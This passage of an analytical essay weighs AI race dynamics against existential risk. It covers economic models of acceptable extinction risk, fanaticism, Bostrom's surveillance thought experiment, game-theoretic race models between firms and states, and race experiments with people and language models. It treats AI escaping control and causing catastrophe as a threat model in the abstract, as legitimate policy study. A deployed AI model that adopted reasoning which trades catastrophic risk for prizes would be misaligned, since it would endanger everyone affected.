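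Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, thinks the call to slow down mixes sincere worry with "crass self-interest" and elitism. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), he argues that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives, so even an honest executive may be wrong about why he wants something. That is a good reason not to rely on Amodei's sincerity. But Goertzel says everyone, himself included, has the same mixed motives, so they can't show that this plan is bad, and a waiting period delays research by the same amount whatever its author's motives were.

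### Promises to share the benefits

Rules can slow a race, but so can sharing the benefits, because companies would have less reason to rush if the losers could count on a good share. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one way to do this, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The promise costs little today, while no company knows whether it will win. That may be changing, since Anthropic, as Karpf notes, has been boasting of a possible $30 trillion market.

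A promise to share a windfall must still hold when the money arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with the rest going to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025. A serious promise would need to be a contract that outsiders could enforce in court. It would also need to bar the company from hiding profits in other companies and guarantee some of the money to people abroad.

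In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the more unusual promise that if a safety-minded project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. Keeping such a promise would end a race at its most dangerous point. But each company would have to trust someone to decide whether its rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough. A company that has just sold shares to the public would also have to explain the decision to its shareholders.

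Sharing profits isn't enough between countries. Even a generous share of American profits wouldn't make China feel safe if America had a decisive strategic advantage. A treaty would have to guarantee every member medicines and access to AI, whoever finished first, and keep the winner from using AI to dominate the others. Governments would have to sign it before anyone had won.

The Toda Peace Institute doubts that a coalition of democracies could do this alone. It wants a United Nations process for verifying the rules, a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks, and a body that sits outside any coalition and has the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be fairer than a coalition led by the United States, but it would need the United States and China to let inspectors into their most valuable datacenters. Neither is likely to agree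 unless the inspectors can check what a computer is being used for without learning secret information.

### A good future without superintelligence

Some people think nobody should build superintelligence for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to enforce a similar prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while people kept the useful AI they already have.

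Most supporters of a prohibition also promise a good future. Max Tegmark wants "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs, such as finding drugs or driving cars safely. People would get many of the cures without having to trust a machine smarter than they are. The cures might come later than Amodei hopes, and some might never come. But someone who thinks superintelligence has even a 10 percent chance of killing everyone could reasonably accept slower cures, particularly if today's AI can still contribute a lot to medicine.

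## How much risk a larger prize can justify

Whether a 10 percent chance of extinction is acceptable depends on what people would get in return. The abundance promise includes both wealth and longer life, which justify very different amounts of risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the clearest account in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which an economics journal published in 2024.

### What wealth is worth

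Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. (He says he made up the 1 percent.) The planner judges how good a year of life is by how much people consume in it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption per person, with today's American average set at 1. Death scores zero, and the constant *ū* makes life score higher than death. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, with Jones's figures, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. The average American then scores 6, someone twice as rich scores 6.5, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7.

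Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year adds 10 percent to consumption. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times a year's consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption, so the planner keeps running it. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and their lives become more valuable by comparison. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

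With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + log *c*. That value reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, which happens after 40 years, when people are about 55 times as rich as today. (Jones compounds growth continuously; annual compounding would give a 45-fold rise.) A 1 percent annual risk of extinction adds up to a 33 percent chance over those 40 years, and the planner accepts it.

With stronger diminishing returns, the planner is far more cautious. When γ is 2, the AI runs for four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. When γ is 3, it runs for less than two and a half years and the total risk is 2 percent. The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss from the first year is 12 percent, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

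### Why longer life justifies more

Jones then considers a single gamble in which building the AI kills everyone at once with some probability. If it doesn't, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, or people become infinitely rich overnight. The AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

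| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) gives a cutoff of 2 percent or less for both higher values of γ when AI brings only growth, so the 4.9 percent may be somewhat high.

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2 or 3, because it can raise the average American's score only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway. Extra years of life don't lose their value this way. As Jones puts it, lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since someone who dies of cancer loses the same thing as someone who dies because of AI. Amodei's hopes for medicine can therefore justify much more danger than Andreessen's hope that goods will cost no more than pencils.

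However, Jones assumes that without the AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. Suppose a safer route, such as ordinary medical research helped by today's AI, would also halve it. Putting the lower death rate on both sides of his formula brings the acceptable risk for γ = 2 down from 29 percent to about 4 percent. To justify a large risk, supporters of superintelligence therefore have to show both that it would cure diseases and that safer routes either wouldn't cure them or would do so much too late.

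### What to spend on reducing the risk

People who accept a risk can still pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much would be worth spending to make it less dangerous.

He starts from Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, giving up about 4 percent of GDP. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

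In the main case of Jones's March 2025 draft, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Jones finds that the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, even if future generations count for nothing. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

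These figures look too high. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. The draft seems to treat ten years of lost income as one year's.

The case for heavy spending is much stronger if the danger is greater than 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. At 5 percent, spending the same year's GDP would buy a risk reduction worth $125,000 per person. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), estimate that a planner would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. Even at 1 percent, much smaller budgets could be worthwhile if some of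 the best safety work is cheap, as it may well be.

### When future generations count fully

Jones's planner cares about future people but gives less weight to later years. If AI brings only wealth, giving later years more weight makes the planner more cautious, and the acceptable risk eventually falls to zero because there is an endless future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, giving later years more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, even when γ is 3, because every later generation also lives longer.

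This strange result holds only if the choice is between building AI now and never building it. If people could wait and build it more safely, later generations would still get their longer lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers an even bigger prize and the option of waiting, and reaches the opposite conclusion.

Bostrom imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Avoiding extinction still matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A year's delay loses less than a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom says that for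 someone who wants as many good lives as possible, the practical rule is "Minimize existential risk!"

In the same essay, he explains why someone with a person-affecting view might disagree. On that view, extinction is a disaster on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, but it doesn't outweigh everything else. If some people alive now have even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy this future, they have a strong reason to want the technology quickly. He developed that side of the argument in his 2026 paper on timing. The same prize can therefore justify a very long wait or a fast launch, depending on whose lives count.

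Putting safety first doesn't always mean going slowly. Jones mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Whether they are right depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a risky system in the world, which grows with every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of exposure to the current system and makes the next advance safer only if researchers use the time to learn something.

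Taken literally, Bostrom's 2003 calculation would also justify delaying the cures for ten million years, or about 100,000 long human lifetimes, to gain one percentage point of safety. Everyone who lived during that time would go without them. Popper objected to sacrificing one generation for the next, and this delay would sacrifice many generations for the sake of caution. Nobody proposes waiting that long for AI, and the delays under discussion are months or years. But a person who thinks the far future outweighs everything else would have no principled reason to stop at years if waiting longer would make AI a little safer.

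### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this "unappealing", and philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. On a fanatical theory, any chance of a prize, however small, is better than any certain good if the prize is large enough. Anyone who multiplies values by probabilities and puts no upper limit on value has to accept this.

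If 10²³ people lived in Bostrom's supercluster at a time, for a century each, a billion years would hold 10³⁰ lives. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing that future would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the eight billion people alive today. If those lives would otherwise never exist, a strict believer in this arithmetic would sacrifice everyone now living to fund the project, even though it would almost certainly fail.

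It is surprisingly hard to find a good rule for refusing such bets. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9 percent of the time, which is a very good trade. The next ticket gives a hundred years and is only slightly less likely to work. After 50,000 such trades, the person has a ticket that would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and they die that night.

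Each trade seemed sensible, but together they lead to disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. We can accept the whole series, which makes our theory reckless. We can hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it, which makes our theory timid. Or we can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

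Timidity is the most natural choice, but it has odd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a win usually saves 10,000, though one win in a hundred saves only 999. Almost anyone would prefer the new raffle. After a thousand changes of this kind, a win nearly always saves an unimaginable number of people, but one win in a hundred saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this final raffle is no better than the original, even though every change looked like a clear improvement.

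Ignoring all very small probabilities doesn't help much. Any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail, so what you ignore depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Putting an upper limit on value is also a problem, because how much good you can still do then depends on how much already exists, perhaps in a distant galaxy. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds fanaticism more plausible than that. He also distrusts our intuitions about small risks, citing an experiment in which people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

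He is right that a 1 percent risk isn't negligible, but a risk of one in 10²¹ is very different. Nobody can tell whether a political program has a one-in-10²¹ chance of producing paradise or the same chance of preventing it. In practice, arguing that an outcome can't be ruled out can support almost any policy and its opposite.

Fanaticism makes Popper's worry worse because it doesn't require the certainty that Berlin's believers had about their path to paradise. A promoter of paradise only has to convince people that the plan might work, and can always answer doubts by promising a bigger paradise. Popper's rule against sacrificing one generation for later ones blocks this argument.

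The main arguments about AI don't depend on fanaticism. Researchers who put the danger at 5 or 10 percent aren't talking about tiny probabilities, and neither is Amodei when he predicts cures within a decade. One useful test is whether an argument still works when the prize is reduced to something finite and familiar, such as the lives of people now alive. The case for safety research passes easily if the risk is anywhere near 5 percent, but the case for Andreessen's 50 billion people mostly fails, because people now living would have to accept a danger for the sake of people who may never exist.

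### Who may accept the risk

All of these calculations add up gains and losses as though they all fell to one person. But only some of the people exposed to the gamble choose to take it, and a gamble that is good on average can still be bad for many of those exposed.

Jones's formula shows how much people could reasonably disagree about what risk to accept. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone with the average American's consumption would accept a total risk of about 4 percent. Someone with half as much would accept about 11 percent, and someone with twice as much would accept none. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and may be readier to gamble for it. But the growth would have to reach them, and the people now deciding how fast to build AI are mostly rich. These decision-makers also stand to gain profits, fame and power, so they may be taking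 a risk they would refuse for their own consumption alone.

Jones writes that the AI labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on outsiders that the labs don't pay for. Normally the law makes companies pay for the harm they do, which gives them a reason to be careful. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate, so any control has to come beforehand.

Requiring everyone to consent to a risk would be too strict. Drivers put pedestrians in danger every day without asking them, so such a rule would ban cars. Most people accept this danger because the risk from each driver is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set the speed limits and test the drivers. An AI company that took a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be imposing a far larger risk, under rules it had largely written itself. A vote in Congress would help, but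 Congress can't consent on behalf of people in other countries. The nearest thing to worldwide consent would be an agreement among many governments, though some of them don't represent their own people.

A government could set a limit on the danger instead of weighing it against the benefits. Gan studies one such proposal from the AI Futures Project, which gives the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. This treats safety more like a right that a company can't override by promising larger benefits. But 1 percent a month is high, because it adds up to about 11 percent over a year, and three companies at the limit would together run a risk of about 30 percent in that time. That is more than Jones's planner would accept for 10 percent growth and a halved death rate when γ is 2 or 3.

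Gan finds that a cap could still greatly reduce the danger. In his scenario, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A policy that puts safety research first lowers this to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. He took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If safety research is unproductive enough, a government can't keep both its promise of a strict cap and its promise of a short delay. The people exposed to the risk should have a say in which promise it breaks.

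### What fear of extinction can excuse

Fear of extinction can distort judgment in the same way as the promise of paradise, because losing an enormous future is as bad as gaining it is good. In the supercluster example, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is also worth 10¹⁸ lives. Someone who accepts that calculation could defend imprisoning or killing a great many people to achieve the reduction. Beckstead and Thomas show that their paradox also arises for terrible outcomes, and think timidity is even harder to defend in those cases.

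*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) explores how far such reasoning might go. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball, if there is one, is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. At least a few people would use one, so governments could prevent disaster only by watching everyone.

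Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers can send a drone or the police. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's GDP. Governments might also jail people on unreliable evidence that there was more than a 1 percent chance they would destroy a city. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been lost, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He adds that a world authority might have to force reluctant countries to take part.

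Bostrom doesn't recommend any of this. He leaves open whether there is a black ball, and says that surveillance could protect tyrants and that a captured world government might never allow reform. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance (Hanson 2018, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*). A permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential risk, so anyone who counts the risk of extinction also has to count the risk that measures to prevent it would lead to such a tyranny.

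Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most direct call for force over AI in a 2023 essay in Time magazine. He proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He thinks building superintelligence would probably cause extinction, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) records, so his conclusion doesn't depend on letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else.

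Suppose an airstrike had a 1 percent chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, which is ten million deaths on average. Counting only people now alive, the strike would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could easily believe that it would. But the threatened country might hide its next datacenter, speed up its work or attack first, and then the strike could raise the risk. Berlin's complaint about sacrifices for paradise also applies, since the people under the bombs would certainly die for a benefit that depends on a forecast.

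But coercion isn't always a sacrifice of this kind. A law that stops a factory from poisoning a river also ultimately relies on force, and few people object, because the factory was endangering others. Blocking a dangerous training run or sending inspectors into a datacenter is much closer to that than to making everyone wear a camera around their neck. These measures restrict the people who create the risk, a court can review them, and the government can lift them if the danger turns out to be small. A country that signs a treaty to limit training runs also agrees to be inspected.

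Bombing a country that never signed the agreement is much harder to justify. Its government could say that nobody has a right to attack it over a prediction, and its neighbors could answer that its datacenters put them at risk without their consent. The case for an attack therefore depends heavily on how strong the evidence of danger is and whether inspections, trade pressure or a better offer could still work.

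## Whether a larger prize makes competitors less careful

The planner in Jones's calculations can stop as soon as the danger outweighs the prize. A company with rivals also has to consider what they will do if it stops. Some bigger prizes make AI developers more reckless, but a benefit that everyone gets, whoever wins, gives competitors a reason to be careful, because a disaster would destroy it.

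### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem that researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability by luck and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

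Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Some people think a rival's success is worse than a disaster, like the Cold Warriors who said they would be "better dead than Red", but the model doesn't allow an enmity above 1.

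In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety a little, it is more likely to win, which matters more to it the higher its enmity. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. The two effects balance when

safety = μ / (*e* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely safe. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by being less careful.

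The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Higher enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams but about 1 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

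More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead.

The size of the prize doesn't appear in these formulas because Armstrong and colleagues set the value of winning at 1. The formulas depend only on how winning, losing to a rival and disaster compare with one another. To find out how a larger prize affects competitors, we have to let its value and the harm from disaster vary separately.

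### A worked example with two teams

Suppose two equally capable teams can each be careful or hasty. The numbers are invented. A careful team never causes a disaster. A hasty team beats a careful one 80 percent of the time, but has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Two teams that make the same choice each win half the time. Winning safely is worth *V*, a rival's safe win is worth (1 − *e*)*V*, and each team loses *D* in a disaster.

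If both are careful, each can expect (1 − 0.5*e*)*V*. If one of them becomes hasty, it can expect 0.72*V* from its own safe wins and 0.2(1 − *e*)*V* from its rival's, minus 0.08*D* for disasters. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives

gain from haste against a careful rival = (0.3*e* − 0.08)*V* − 0.08*D*

When enmity is below about 0.27, the part in brackets is negative, so no prize is large enough to make haste worthwhile. When enmity is 0.5, haste is worthwhile once *V* exceeds about 1.14 times *D*. A larger prize can therefore make a team careless, but only if the team minds losing enough.

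A rival that is already hasty changes the calculation:

gain from haste against a hasty rival = (0.27*e* − 0.02)*V* − 0.02*D*

With enmity at 0.5, a team now does better by being hasty once *V* is more than about 0.17 times *D*, because being careful protects it much less when its rival may cause the disaster anyway. Even at an enmity of 0.2, two teams that expect each other to be hasty will both be hasty once *V* is more than about 0.59 times *D*, although each would do better if both were careful. So each team's expectations matter a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they point out that a country's own behavior affects whether its opponent races.

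The example also shows why the abundance promise and the advantage promise have opposite effects. Suppose *V* consists of a shared benefit *S*, which both teams get if either succeeds, and an advantage *A*, which only the winner gets. Enmity is then *A* divided by *V*, and the two gains become

against a careful rival: 0.22*A* − 0.08(*S* + *D*)

against a hasty rival: 0.25*A* − 0.02(*S* + *D*)

A larger shared benefit has the same effect as a worse disaster, since a disaster would take the benefit away. Promising a cancer cure should make both teams more careful if the cure would reach everyone no matter who built the AI, whereas promising the winner military dominance should make them less careful.

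But it is much easier to keep careful teams careful than to make hasty teams careful. Caution is the better choice against a careful rival once *S* and *D* together are more than 2.75 times *A*, but against a hasty rival only once they are more than 12.5 times *A*.

### When the promise of abundance still makes companies hurry

All this assumes that competitors care about benefits that go to other people. A company that cares only about profit counts just the share of the value that innovators keep, about 2 percent by Nordhaus's estimate, and it could lose most of that if a rival wins. Its enmity could be close to 1 even if the public's is close to 0. A promise to share the profits would lower the company's enmity, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong's model to study one such promise.

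Wanting good things for everyone doesn't guarantee low enmity either. A founder who hopes to cure cancer for the whole world may think that rivals would botch the safety work or keep the cure for themselves, and so see little value in a rival's victory. If two founders think this way about each other, they will race as hard as two enemies would, each sincerely believing it is for humanity's sake. Amodei's fear of what an authoritarian state would do with powerful AI has the same effect, whether or not the fear is justified.

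Sharing the prize perfectly would end the rush to be first, but competitors would still have a reason to hurry because people would die waiting for cures.

### Later models of competing companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two kinds of prize directly. Three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a stake in the industry, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. The earlier a company finishes, the better its chance of winning. Gan varies how much of the industry's total value goes to the winner alone:

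| Winner's prize as a share of total value | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

If the companies followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would spend only 0.06 percent on capability and the risk would be 6 percent. Doubling both the stakes and the prize would not change the companies' behavior, since a catastrophe would wipe out both. As in the two-team example, they hurry because of the part of the prize that only one of them can have.

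The direction of these results is more informative than the numbers, which depend on Gan's assumptions. The 75 percent in the middle row comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the model until racing companies spent half their computing power on capability. When he assumes a 25 percent risk at full speed instead, the contest for the prize explains about 44 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent. The rest comes from each company ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. So even without a prize for coming first, companies would go faster than is good for them as a group.

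The risk also depends on how many companies compete. In Gan's main case it is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies make the race riskier, using a model where companies divide their resources between speed and safety. In that model, once there are enough companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

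In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms would race despite the risk of catastrophe "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about. It also means a company's decision to race is poor evidence that its leaders think racing is safe.

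One careful company can help, but not very much. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when a firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan estimates that if one of three companies cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

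Extra safety work is also less effective in a race. If all companies in Gan's model have to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, they respond by putting more into capability as well, at the expense of their customers. The risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the companies also follow a common rule on speed.

### When rivals can restrain each other

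In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance AI. AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety research can handle, but once it goes further, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

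If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable but constant racing is not, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while. In between, either can happen. Suppose the danger beyond the line is constant, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 10 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 5 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. Under the paper's formulas, pacing is then possible when the yearly risk of disaster is at least 2.5 percent, and constant racing is ruled out when it is above 5 percent.

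If the rival's progress lowered profits by 8 percent instead, pacing would become possible at a yearly risk of only 1 percent. That seems to contradict what Armstrong found about enmity, but when each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once, neither can get ahead by cheating. Both would race and their gains would largely cancel out, so firms that would hurt each other more by racing have more to gain from a truce.

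This works less well when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that if new models stay secret until release, a cheating firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. At middling levels of danger, pacing then lasts only if that delay is short. The effect of information therefore depends on what teams learn and how they can respond. Knowing that a rival is close behind may tempt a team to cut corners, but being able to watch that rival lets both keep a promise to slow down.

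The leading firm also keeps racing if AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states. Each can pause to make its AI completely safe, or race and accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. The paper's formulas then imply that a state will keep to a mutual pause if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. It will pause while its rival races only if the harm is at least about nine times that value. Between those thresholds, each state prefers to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps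 30 percent of the value of a win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 6.

Some models reach a gloomier conclusion because they leave the catastrophe out of each side's goals. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety slows progress, so each country cuts it to the minimum. This result is unsurprising, because the formula doesn't make a country worse off if AI escapes control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds growing existential risk to a series of race models, and cooperation becomes possible.

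### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They paired participants online and analyzed the choices of 338. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

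At 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Players still chose Unsafe often. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who liked risk more would choose Unsafe more often, but neither prediction came true.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied their rivals. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the two-team example, in which a rival's haste makes haste more attractive to the other team. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead seemed to choose Unsafe less often, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and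 not significant in another.

The prize was always 100 units, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger prize makes people less careful. As in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the same kind of race, a reckless winner could lose everything while the rival kept what they had earned. But with AI, everyone could suffer from the winner's mistake. A better test would vary the winner's prize and the shared benefit separately and make both players lose earnings in a disaster.

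Researchers can run many more games with language models than with people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same race in groups of two to five. The models followed no common strategy, and adding players had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe. Some could recite the rules but couldn't keep track of the race or work out their expected winnings. Presenting the same game differently could also change their choices. A simulation like this is better evidence about the models and the prompts than about how companies or governments would behave.

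### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that each side knows how far ahead or behind it is, or at least how likely it is to win, but real governments may not know this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often unreliable. Two sides could both believe they are behind and hurry to catch up. They could also both want to slow down but fail because neither can check what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh include a delay in what firms can see, but their firms always learn the truth in the end.

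The models also treat a country or company as if it were one person. Roussel and colleagues mention that American presidents face an election every four years, so a government may want a quick success even when the country would do better to wait. Similarly, a chief executive may badly want to beat a rival whose success many of the company's engineers would welcome, so the company's enmity depends on who makes its decisions.

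The choice between racing and pausing is also too simple, because developers can keep working while they spend more on safety. This is roughly what Amodei proposes. Roussel and colleagues expect this could be the best choice under some conditions, but their model doesn't include it.

Disagreement about the risk may matter most. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom with sliders, and such estimates can greatly change the answer in the two-team example. If a team thinks haste carries a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 10 percent, a large enough prize will tempt it to hurry at any enmity above about 0.03. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, its enmity has to be above 0.8. Two teams with the same goals and the same feelings about each other can therefore make opposite choices. The more optimistic team will hurry, which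 gives its more worried rival more reason to hurry too.

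## Whether there is a race with China that can be won

When people in Washington worry that slowing AI development would let a rival get ahead, they nearly always mean China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. Many who made this argument to him first admitted that they weren't experts on China. They assumed that falling behind would be a disaster and that China is trying to win the same race, and either assumption could be wrong.

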